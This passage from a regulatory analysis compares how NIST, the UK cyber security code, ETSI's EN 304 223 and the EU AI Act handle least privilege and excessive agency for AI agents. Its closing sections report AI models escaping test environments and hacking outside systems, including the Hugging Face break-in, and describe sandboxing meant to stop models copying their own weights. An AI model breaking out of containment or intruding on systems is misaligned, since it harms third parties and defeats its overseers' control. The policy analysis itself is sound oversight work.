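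A request for information creates no duty and does not commit NIST to any answer. But the responses record who proposed what, which could help trace the sources of a later NIST text.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory followed with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and took comments on it until 2 April. National Law Review describes it as an examination of how well existing identity standards suit agents that run continuously and use several systems in sequence. One such standard is OAuth, which lets a user grant an application access without handing over a password. The article lists the practical questions:

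- How does an agent prove who it is?
- Can it inherit a user's permissions, or gain higher ones?
- Who is responsible when it does something unauthorised?
- How does someone withdraw its access in the middle of a task?

These questions matter for least privilege because computer systems attach rights to identities. If an agent works under an employee's login, the file server can't distinguish the two, so it can't give the agent fewer rights. Giving the agent its own identity allows someone to narrow its permissions, though it doesn't narrow them by itself. Singapore's IMDA conceded that most authorisation systems rely on rights fixed in advance, and a separate identity would also help with that problem.

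On 17 February CAISI brought this work together in the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the initiative into industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors.

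The initiative and OWASP start from nearly opposite concerns. OWASP asks which tools and rights a developer can take away from an agent. NIST complains in its announcement that agents' usefulness is "constrained by their ability to interact with external systems and internal data", and the stated aims include wide adoption and American dominance in the technology. The two approaches can be compatible, because a company that can identify its agents and limit each one precisely may reasonably connect them to more systems than a company that can't. But a standard that makes connections easy will also make unnecessary ones easy, unless someone also writes the rule about which connections an agent needs.

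### How an overlay fills in the blanks

That rule would most naturally go into Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The controls are general because the catalogue covers every kind of computer system, and many have a blank for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to do something. An overlay is a set of these controls adapted for one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the people writing an overlay can choose controls, change their wording, add guidance and fill in the blanks.

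The only detailed sample for AI so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop on 14 January. It covers predictive AI for tasks such as forecasting machine maintenance needs and screening job applicants. Two of its entries show how much or how little an overlay can change.

| | RA-05, scanning for vulnerabilities | AC-06, least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| General control | Scan at a frequency that the organisation sets | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need |
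| Addition in the draft overlay | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk | An explanation that the rule covers non-human identities, including AI agents, and a suggestion to give services their own identities |
| What an outsider can newly check | Whether a scan followed each deployment and each major change | Very little |

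For scanning, NIST replaced most of a blank with events that have a date in a log. The last part still leaves the choice to the organisation, and people could disagree about which changes are "significant", but an auditor has dates to check. For least privilege, NIST only expanded the discussion, the part of a control that explains it without adding requirements. The new text is useful because it makes clear that the control covers agents, but it doesn't require anyone to write down an agent's tasks.

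The least-privilege entry is typical of the sample. NIST tailored eleven controls in the outline, expanding the discussion in all eleven and filling in a blank in one, but it did not change the requirement itself in any of them. NIST presents the list as incomplete and asked for comments on its level of detail, so later drafts may be firmer.

An agent overlay could do much more by the same method. Under AC-6(7), a supplement to the catalogue's least-privilege control, an organisation reviews privileges at a frequency it chooses. An overlay could replace that choice with "every month, and whenever someone connects a new tool". An auditor could then compare the review dates with the dates on which tools were connected. This wording is illustrative, though France's ANSSI has already suggested monthly reviews of what outside AI tools can access.

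NIST's method for building the overlays may miss failures that involve no attacker. NIST starts from the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and maps each one to controls that would counter it. The outline pairs least privilege (AC-06) with two kinds of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model or its training data. The taxonomy leaves out failures without an attacker, such as an agent misreading a request and deleting a database, but OWASP's definition of excessive agency includes them. Narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases, so the omission matters less for AC-06 than for limits on autonomy. Overlays based only on attacks might never include a rule that an agent must ask before it deletes records.

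### The agent volume comes last

NIST (2025) announced the overlay project on 14 August 2025 with a concept paper covering five uses of AI, two of which involve agents. The single-agent overlay is for systems that make decisions and take actions "with limited human supervision", and the multi-agent overlay is for several such agents working together. DHInsights, a publication that summarised the paper, gives workplace copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents.

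In its January outline, NIST divided the work into five publications and proposed to release them in this order:

| Publication | Subject | Planned first draft |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | By the end of June 2026 |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | By the end of June 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Later in 2026 or in 2027 |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Later in 2026 or in 2027 |
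| IR 8605D | Using single agents and multi-agent systems | Later in 2026 or in 2027, after the others |

NIST plans to finalise the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources", but already appears to be behind schedule. In early December 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only the concept paper and the January outline. It had no overlay for agents and no drafts of the first two volumes, five months after their target date.

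The order makes some sense, because most agents run on generative models, so the agent volume can build on the generative one, and because the work on agents' identities is unfinished. But it puts guidance on agents, which can do damage directly, after guidance on software that forecasts machine failures, even though organisations are already connecting agents to mailboxes and payment systems. Until the agent volume appears, security teams have to adapt the general controls themselves, and two teams with identical agents may well do so differently.

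NIST did rename the project on time. On 20 October 2026, it changed the name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the 29 September executive order on terminology. The project's page has the new title and describes "SI agent systems", but it links to an outline about "AI systems" because NIST left its earlier documents unchanged. In the control catalogue, "SI" already labels the family of controls for system and information integrity, such as SI-04 on monitoring. The new name doesn't change what the overlays will cover, and an ordinary coding assistant still falls under them.

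### NIST's own sources, and who would have to comply

The evidence that NIST took its ideas on limiting agents from OWASP is weak. The generative AI profile contains one link to OWASP, Vassilev works with both organisations, and the mailbox example appears in both organisations' publications. But the least-privilege entry in the draft overlay extends a control that NIST has had since 2005, NIST selects the overlay's controls using its own taxonomy, and the hijacking tests grew out of academic research. The similarities come more from shared sources than from borrowing. Limits on autonomy would be better evidence of borrowing, but NIST has published hardly anything on which actions an agent may take without approval.

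A company can ignore the profile, the taxonomy and the hijacking results without breaking any NIST rule. NIST describes its AI framework as voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their taxonomy establishes no legal standard, no legal requirement and no "defense under any law".

National Law Review said in February that the initiative turns agent risk into "a regulatory compliance obligation". The article's argument is more modest. It predicts that industry will adopt NIST's voluntary standards, regulators will then write them into their requirements, and lawyers will cite them as evidence of reasonable care. It notes that the 2023 AI framework was incorporated into executive orders, state laws and federal procurement within 18 months. That is a fair precedent for a finished text, but regulators can't incorporate controls that NIST hasn't written. For agents, the article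 expected sector-specific guidance to start appearing by the end of 2026 and regulators to adopt it in 2027. The overlays, at least, aren't moving that fast.

Federal agencies have a legal duty to apply controls from NIST's catalogue, but an overlay wouldn't automatically bind even them. In its outline, NIST writes that the organisation applies and tailors the predictive overlay "on an as-needed basis", and it assumes that the organisation already has the catalogue's moderate set of controls in place, including least privilege. Auditors can therefore already criticise an agency under the general least-privilege control if it gives an agent far more access than the agent's work requires. An overlay could make that criticism much easier to prove if it required the agency to record the agent's purpose and the access rights it needs.

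## The UK code of practice and the European standard built on it

NIST has yet to publish its overlay for agents, but by January 2025 the UK government had published a one-sentence limit on AI systems' permissions in its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. In December 2025 ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, adopted the same sentence as part of a European Standard. The sentence uses "shall" and is closer to a formal rule than anything in the agencies' advice or Singapore's framework, but it binds only organisations that choose to follow it or sign a contract that requires it.

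### Who has to do what

DSIT arranged the Code's 72 provisions under thirteen principles, which follow an AI system from design to disposal. The principles cover staff training, secure design, threats, human responsibility, assets, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation, testing, communication with users, updates, monitoring, and the deletion of data and models. DSIT wrote the Code for all AI systems, and it never mentions agents by name.

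The Code has five audiences. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy one in their organisation. Data custodians control the data that the model or system uses. End-users are the employees and consumers who use it, and "affected entities" are people and technologies it affects less directly. A company that builds an agent and runs it in-house is both a developer and a system operator. Firms that sell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside the Code's scope.

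Besides "shall", DSIT uses "should" for recommendations and "may" for possibilities. Its 2024 draft used "can" or "could" instead of "may". According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), anyone who wants to follow the Code must meet at least every "shall". A company can therefore skip a "should" and still claim to follow the Code.

### One sentence on permissions

Provision 2.6 applies when an AI system will interact with other systems or data sources, inside or outside the organisation. Developers and system operators "shall ensure" that its permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed".

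The first half closely matches OWASP's advice on excessive permissions. OWASP's example of a database reader whose login can also delete records would fail it. The second half goes further because it also applies to permissions the system needs. OWASP's booking agent needs permission to book, but a risk assessment could still cover what happens if someone tricks it into reserving 500 seats.

The word "functionality" weakens this duty. Suppose a vendor sells an email assistant that can read, write and send messages, and a customer wants it only for summaries. The vendor could argue that the product's functionality requires all three permissions. The customer, as system operator, has the same duty and ought to judge functionality by its own use, but DSIT doesn't say so explicitly. Provision 2.1 helps because it requires organisations to document the business need before they decide to create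 an AI system. An organisation that had recorded its need as "summarise incoming mail" would struggle to justify a permission to send.

DSIT deals with OWASP's other two causes less directly.

| OWASP's cause | Nearest provision in the Code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | 2.6: permissions "shall" be only those required, and risk assessed | A test for what is "required" |
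| Excessive functionality | 3.1.2: developers "shall" manage the security risks of models with superfluous functions | Surplus tools connected to the model |
| Excessive autonomy | 4.1: designers "should" make human oversight possible; 4.3: where oversight is a risk control, they "shall" support it with technical measures | A list of actions that need approval |

Provision 4.3 applies only to organisations that rely on human oversight. That condition matters for OWASP's mailbox assistant only if its job includes answering mail, since provision 2.6 would otherwise limit it to a read-only login. No provision specifically requires a person to check a reply before it goes out.

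DSIT's 2024 draft was firmer on this point, proposing that developers and operators "shall" provide effective safeguards around a model's outputs "through non-AI components and processes", with trained human oversight as one option. Ordinary software that blocks a forbidden action would have met that requirement. DSIT rewrote the whole principle after some respondents misunderstood its focus and others objected to the burden, and the new version dropped the general requirement for non-AI safeguards.

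### Where the sentence came from

The draft also contains the best evidence of the provision's origin. In two sentences explaining the provision, then numbered 2.5, DSIT wrote that the identities an AI system uses should be "constrained in scope and privilege to the access required" and called for fail-safes, both AI and non-AI, outside the system if necessary. The joint guidelines of November 2023 had asked for restrictions on an AI component's actions, also with external fail-safes if necessary. That shared detail is unlikely to be a coincidence, and DSIT says that it based the Code on those guidelines. DSIT probably took the guidelines' limit on actions and restated it as the older rule of least privilege.

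DSIT dropped both explanatory sentences from the final Code. It also added "data sources" and specified that the provision concerns permissions "on other systems". In the government response, DSIT mentions only that it added wording to clarify the scope. The sentence about identities was worth keeping, because an agent that shares an employee's login has all the employee's rights.

The "OWASP 2024" in the heading above the provision refers to the AI Exchange, Rob van der Veer's project, and not to the ranked list, according to the bibliography in DSIT's 2024 consultation document. That bibliography came from Mindgard's *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, a literature study that DSIT commissioned. Mindgard found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 sources, and DSIT used the findings to indicate "crossovers" between publications and its principles. Some of these crossovers are hard to see,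 since one of the thirteen references for secure design, for example, is OpenAI's web page introducing ChatGPT.

The implementation guide is another matter. In his entry for provision 2.6, Sotiropoulos explains that nobody can fully predict the actions of "agentic systems" and that an attacker may coerce them, so organisations must take "extreme care" over the accounts they use. He tells developers of a chatbot that drives other services, such as a booking system, to review it against excessive agency as OWASP defines it, and he links to OWASP's entry. He also suggests that they:

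- list every proposed integration with its permissions, and ask a security specialist what harm the system could do with them
- examine what would happen if the system used the integrations in the wrong order or for unintended purposes

The second suggestion addresses tool misuse, which the excessive agency entry only partly covers. Sotiropoulos cites that entry again under superfluous functions, where his own examples are model features such as speech and image processing.

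The guide cites OWASP's entry and uses its distinctive term, which are the two strongest grades of evidence for uptake. But Sotiropoulos's glossary defines excessive agency loosely, as the capability to decide or act "beyond its intended scope", and omits the three causes. Organisations may also meet the Code's provisions in ways the guide doesn't describe, so a company can skip the excessive agency review and still comply with provision 2.6.

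### What respondents objected to

DSIT received 123 responses to its consultation, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Its overall plan was a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question on this plan, 80% agreed and 11% disagreed. The main objections were that another standard was unnecessary and that the government should make the requirements mandatory at once. Only 32 respondents explained their answers, so each objection came from a handful of respondents.

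DSIT answered the call for mandatory rules by pointing to the scale of support for its plan. This is a weak reply, because the question didn't ask respondents to choose between voluntary and mandatory requirements, and some wanted a mandate later. DSIT had given better reasons in the consultation document. It wanted to understand the evidence more fully and build international agreement before regulating, and it thought industry should lead any certification scheme.

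The UK has turned a voluntary code into law before. The government published a code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018 and later built on it in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which made security requirements for such products enforceable. But waiting for legislation is risky, because many businesses don't yet have protections in place. In a DSIT-commissioned survey of 350 businesses using or considering AI, 47% had no AI-specific security practices and another 13% weren't sure whether they did.

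Respondents were less happy with the level of detail. Of the 107 who answered, 45% thought the draft had enough, 32% thought it didn't, and the rest didn't know. DSIT called the 45% "a majority". It didn't want the Code to be prescriptive, so it commissioned the guide instead of adding sub-provisions.

For the same reason, DSIT removed specific time periods. The draft had required organisations to review their security awareness material "at least every six months", which an outsider could have checked by comparing the dates on two documents. In the final Code, DSIT replaced this with "regularly", which Sotiropoulos explains can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

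### From the Code to a European Standard

DSIT took the Code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification based on the Code, TS 104 223, on 23 April 2025. The European Standard, EN 304 223, followed on 8 December, a little over ten months after the Code. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), version 2.1.1 of that standard, repeats the permissions sentence from the Code's provision 2.6 word for word in provision 5.1.2-6.

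ETSI also kept the Code's provisions on superfluous functions and human oversight. It replaced the reference to the ChatGPT page with one to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and it identifies the OWASP source as the AI Exchange. The standard's definition of an AI system covers outputs "such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions", and actions appear only in a note to another definition. Agents still fall within the standard's scope, but readers have to infer this. DSIT plans to update the Code and guide to mirror ETSI's versions, so any later ETSI changes should also be carried into the British text.

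A European Standard has more standing than a technical specification. National standards organisations vote to approve it, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports they did for EN 304 223. They then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict. The deadline for adopting EN 304 223 and withdrawing conflicting standards was 30 September 2026. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, Slovenia's standards body published ETSI's standard (2026) a week later, and ISS (2026), the Serbian body, published it on 31 March. Serbia isn't in the European Union, which shows that these adoptions have little to do with EU law. Adoption commits the standards bodies but doesn't require companies to follow the standard.

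A harmonised standard is a European Standard that the European Commission has requested to support a particular EU law. It gives companies a presumption of conformity with that law only once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), the Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223, shows no link to an EU law and lists "None" under "Directives or regulations". ETSI notes that the standard's developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act and its system operators can be "deployers". This helps companies match the two sets of terms but does not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act.

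### What an assessor could check

The permissions sentence is clear on two of the six questions about binding force. Developers and system operators have to act, and the verb is "shall". The threshold is much less clear. An assessor can check whether a risk assessment exists, but the standard doesn't specify how thorough it must be. Another provision lets operators choose their controls in light of cost and their own tolerance for risk. Two competent assessors could also disagree about which permissions are "required" for the same agent.

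Sotiropoulos left verification methods out of his guide because standards bodies have their own process for writing them. ETSI leaves these methods to a companion document, TS 104 216, on assessing conformance with EN 304 223. ETSI lists TS 104 216 among references that may be useful but "are not required for conformance", so a company can claim to meet the standard without using it.

Several other "shall" provisions would give an assessor some of the evidence for judging an agent's permissions:

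- the documented business requirements
- an inventory of assets, including how they connect to each other
- logs of system and user actions, which may reveal a permission that the agent has never used

An agent may need a permission only in an emergency, so an unused permission isn't always surplus. The standard doesn't require a list matching each permission to the function that needs it, but ETSI could add that requirement in one sentence.

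A permission can also change the day after an audit. ETSI (2026) addressed this general problem in January with TS 104 008, a method for assessing AI systems automatically and continuously, because it considered audits at a single point in time no longer enough. Software could compare an agent's current permissions with an approved list every hour, but someone would first have to write and approve the list.

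Neither the Code nor the standard sets a penalty, so any legal consequences depend on a contract or another law. Sotiropoulos advises organisations to ask their cloud and model providers for evidence that they follow the Code. A customer that writes EN 304 223 into a contract can hold its supplier to provision 5.1.2-6, but the two may still disagree about what the agent's functionality required. A careful customer would attach a list of permitted actions to the contract, which would probably settle more disputes than the standard.

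## The EU AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, is binding on companies that sell or use AI in the European Union and carries fines for breaches, whereas EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract. The Act refers to autonomy, tools, human oversight and cybersecurity, but no article requires developers to give an agent only the tools and permissions its task needs.

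The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is an application, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. The Act calls a company that develops either one a provider, and an organisation that uses a system a deployer. Both sets of rules matter for agents, because an agent is usually a system built on a general-purpose model.

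### Autonomy as part of a definition

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", as quoted in LegalAIR, a guide to the Act. This phrase helps determine which software the Act covers. The definition covers an agent that chooses its own steps, but not a payroll script that only applies a programmer's rules.

The definition of an AI system in Article 3 covers "varying levels" of autonomy and sets no upper limit, so a developer can't breach it by letting an agent decide too much. Any limit has to come from the duties that the Act attaches to particular systems and models.

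### Oversight and cybersecurity for high-risk uses

Articles 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. These are mostly systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or safety components of regulated products such as machinery. Some systems in the listed areas are not high-risk, for example if they only prepare material for an assessment. But *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that one that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

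The category therefore depends on what a system is for, and hardly at all on what it has permission to do. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall within it even if it could only read their CVs, while OWASP's mailbox assistant almost certainly would not, even with a login that could delete every message in the company.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including by overriding a system's output and stopping it. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. OWASP's remedy for excessive autonomy is instead to require a person's approval before a high-impact action. An agent that rejects 500 applicants in a few seconds may finish before anyone can stop it. An inspector could call such oversight ineffective, but Article 14 contains no general list of actions that need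 a person's approval first.

The EU AI Act sets a specific rule for human confirmation in only one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is a binding criterion because an inspector can ask for the two confirmations. The Act has no similar rules for payments or deletions, though lawmakers could have written them.

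Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers have to make these systems resilient to errors and to attackers who exploit their weaknesses. Narrow permissions would help with both, but the article doesn't mention least privilege, and a provider may choose other measures.

Two less obvious duties come closer to limiting surplus access. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and an inspector could argue that an unneeded delete function is a risk the provider should have removed. Providers must also document a system's intended purpose and how it interacts with other software. An inspector could compare these records to find connections that the purpose doesn't explain. The inspector would still have to show that a surplus connection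 breached Article 9 or 15, because the Act doesn't make surplus access a breach in itself.

The Commission included human oversight and cybersecurity in Articles 14 and 15 of its April 2021 proposal. OWASP published its first list for language-model applications two years later, so these provisions did not come from OWASP.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

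| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 partly because technical standards were late. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into requirements that a provider can build to and an assessor can test. The standard most relevant to least privilege is prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard. It was not officially recognised in summer 2026, so following it gave no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

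The extra time could be useful if the standard's drafters use it to require a list matching each permission to the function that needs it, which EN 304 223 lacks. But the delay lets a company run a recruitment agent until December 2027 without meeting Article 14. Enforcement may also start unevenly, because national authorities will do much of it. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would act as their single point of contact.

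### What the annex on tools and autonomy does

Annex XIII refers to both a model's tools and its autonomy. It is part of the rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which concern large-scale harm from the most capable models.

Under *Article 51*, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A model also enters if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria for that decision. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to", in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI.

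The annex gives no number of tools or degree of autonomy that triggers designation. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for an "overall assessment" of all the criteria, which also include the size of the training data and the number of users. The European Commission writes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

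Suppose two companies each train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. One model only answers questions. The other can operate a browser, run code and work unattended for days. Point (e) gives the Commission a reason to designate the second model. Article 55 would then require its provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The provider could keep all three capabilities as long as it met those duties.

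For a model above the threshold, point (e) matters even less, because the presumption already triggers the Article 55 duties. The criterion mainly helps the Commission catch smaller models that are unusually capable of acting.

It also covers the model, whereas excessive agency usually arises in the application. A model provider may know that customers connect its model to mailboxes, but it won't normally know that one of them connected it with an administrator's login.

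### What the code says about agents

The Act leaves open how a provider should meet Article 55. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which it published on 10 July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It doesn't apply to AI systems, but signatories agree to consider the software that others may build their models into.

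The full text, which is also available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists sources of systemic risk for signatories to consider. Several concern agents:

- the capability to operate autonomously
- the capability to evade human oversight
- the capability to use tools, including operating a computer
- access to tools, computing power or physical systems
- the level of human oversight, for example how autonomous the model is
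- interactions with other AI models and systems

The distinction between a model's capability to use tools and its access to them is a good one. A model may be very good at operating a computer but have no access to one. Access is close to what Singapore's IMDA calls action-space. A provider or customer can change it quickly, whereas changing a capability usually means more training. But the drafters list access as something to assess, so a signatory can judge the risk acceptable and leave every tool connected.

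Signatories also have to test a model with tools equivalent to those it will probably have in use, and to draw out at least as much capability as a relevant attacker could. This is sensible, since a test without a browser would reveal little about an agent that has one. It also means testers may have to give a model more power than an ordinary customer would. Under the code, testing teams should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, with security measures to match. OpenAI was running a test of this general kind, with safeguards switched off, when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

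The code's examples of safety mitigations are less relevant to agents. They include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and releasing it first to vetted users. One example directly mentions techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models and monitor incidents. No example limits which tools an agent can call or makes it wait for approval. The list isn't exhaustive, so a signatory could adopt either measure, but the code requires only that its mitigations be "appropriate".

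The code's most easily checked commitment about tools is a reporting requirement. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The code lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that may undermine that justification. If it does, and the provider is making the change deliberately, the provider has to redo the assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. The AI Office could compare the date of the report with the date the new tool went live. This check is limited because the provider first decides whether the tool has "materially undermined" its earlier reasoning.

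The chapter doesn't mention OWASP or use the terms "excessive agency" or "least privilege". It recommends some of the same attention to tools and autonomy, but that similarity is the weakest grade of evidence for uptake. The chapter also addresses a different problem. It requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An agent that deletes one company's customer records wouldn't normally fall under any of them.

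### Who can reach the model, and what the agent can reach

The chapter's strict access rules protect a model's parameters, or weights, from theft and are not limits on agents. For unreleased parameters, the Future of Life Institute's edition gives the measure as "explicitly authorising only required software and persons". The provider enforces this with multi-factor authentication and checks the authorisations at least every six months.

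That amounts to least privilege, though it doesn't use the term, and an auditor can check whether the interval is met. But the measure limits access to the model, as the 2024 deployment advice from the NSA and its partners did.

| | Access to the model | Access by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule limits | Staff and software that can reach the parameters | The agent's tools and logins |
| Harm it prevents | Theft or leaking of the model | Damage to other people's data, money or systems |
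| Treatment in the code | Only required access, checked at least every six months | Assessed as a source of risk, with no general limit |

A signatory to the code could protect its model's parameters perfectly and still sell access to a customer that connects the model to every mailbox in its own company.

Sandboxes are a partial exception, because they restrict the model itself. The code of practice counts AI models among possible "insider threats" and calls for signatories to isolate them in virtual machines or similar environments. But the stated objective is to stop a model from copying its own parameters out of the company. A sandbox that achieves this may also stop a model from attacking outsiders, but a provider could block large outgoing transfers and still leave a route to someone else's server. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

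### What signing changes

Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds a provider whether or not it signs. A signatory can point to the code when the AI Office asks how it complies, while other providers have to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Samwald and colleagues state in the code's objectives that even full adherence isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The code still has some legal weight, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. This gives the code more force than a purely voluntary framework such as Singapore's, but less than a statute.

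Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

For the first year, the AI Office could only engage with providers informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A regulation followed on 10 August that covers how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The Commission intends to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those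 aren't enough (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

Judged by the six questions about binding force, this regime is much stronger than anything from NIST, ETSI or Singapore on who checks compliance and what happens after a breach, but its threshold is weak. Signatories write their own criteria for whether a risk is acceptable, though they must define measurable tiers for the four specified risks and justify them to the AI Office. An official can challenge a poor justification, but the text has no limit to check a model's tools against.

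In a statement published with the chapter in 2025, its chairs and vice-chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They praised the existing staff but warned that there were too few of them and that nobody had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

### The first enforcement concerns escaped agents

The AI Office's first enforcement work centred on agents. On 30 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said the next day that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

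The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers needed to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

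Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. This is about containing an agent, but it concerns the provider's own test environment rather than a customer's permissions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient.

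No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies and might open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from testing, and Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the research exemption covers testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside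 the laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

Stanciuc reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg also suggested the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code gives this some support, because signatories agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities the Act excludes. The Commission's case would be stronger for any model already on the EU market during the tests, since the exemption covers testing before release. OpenAI's test combined GPT-5.6 Sol with an internal prototype, so the exemption may cover only one of the two models.

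The duty to report incidents may be easier to enforce than the duty to prevent them. Under the code, a signatory has five days to send an initial report once it learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office can check compliance by comparing the date the signatory learned of its model's involvement with the date it sent the report. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. His complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI missed a deadline, but it raises the question of whether the company did.

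### Do the Act's categories suit agents?

In its help-desk answer, the European Commission says the Act needs no separate category for agents because its existing definitions are enough. It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The law firm ECIJA, in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), took this to mean that the Act fully covers agents. In the title, "brokers" is a mistranslation of "agents", and "RIA" is the firm's abbreviation for the Act.

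This is right as far as the definitions go, and it stops developers from escaping the Act by calling a product an agent. The Commission is more careful than ECIJA. It writes "typically" because people use "agent" for different kinds of software, and it calls its views on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office has invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security, which suggests it doesn't yet consider its methods sufficient.

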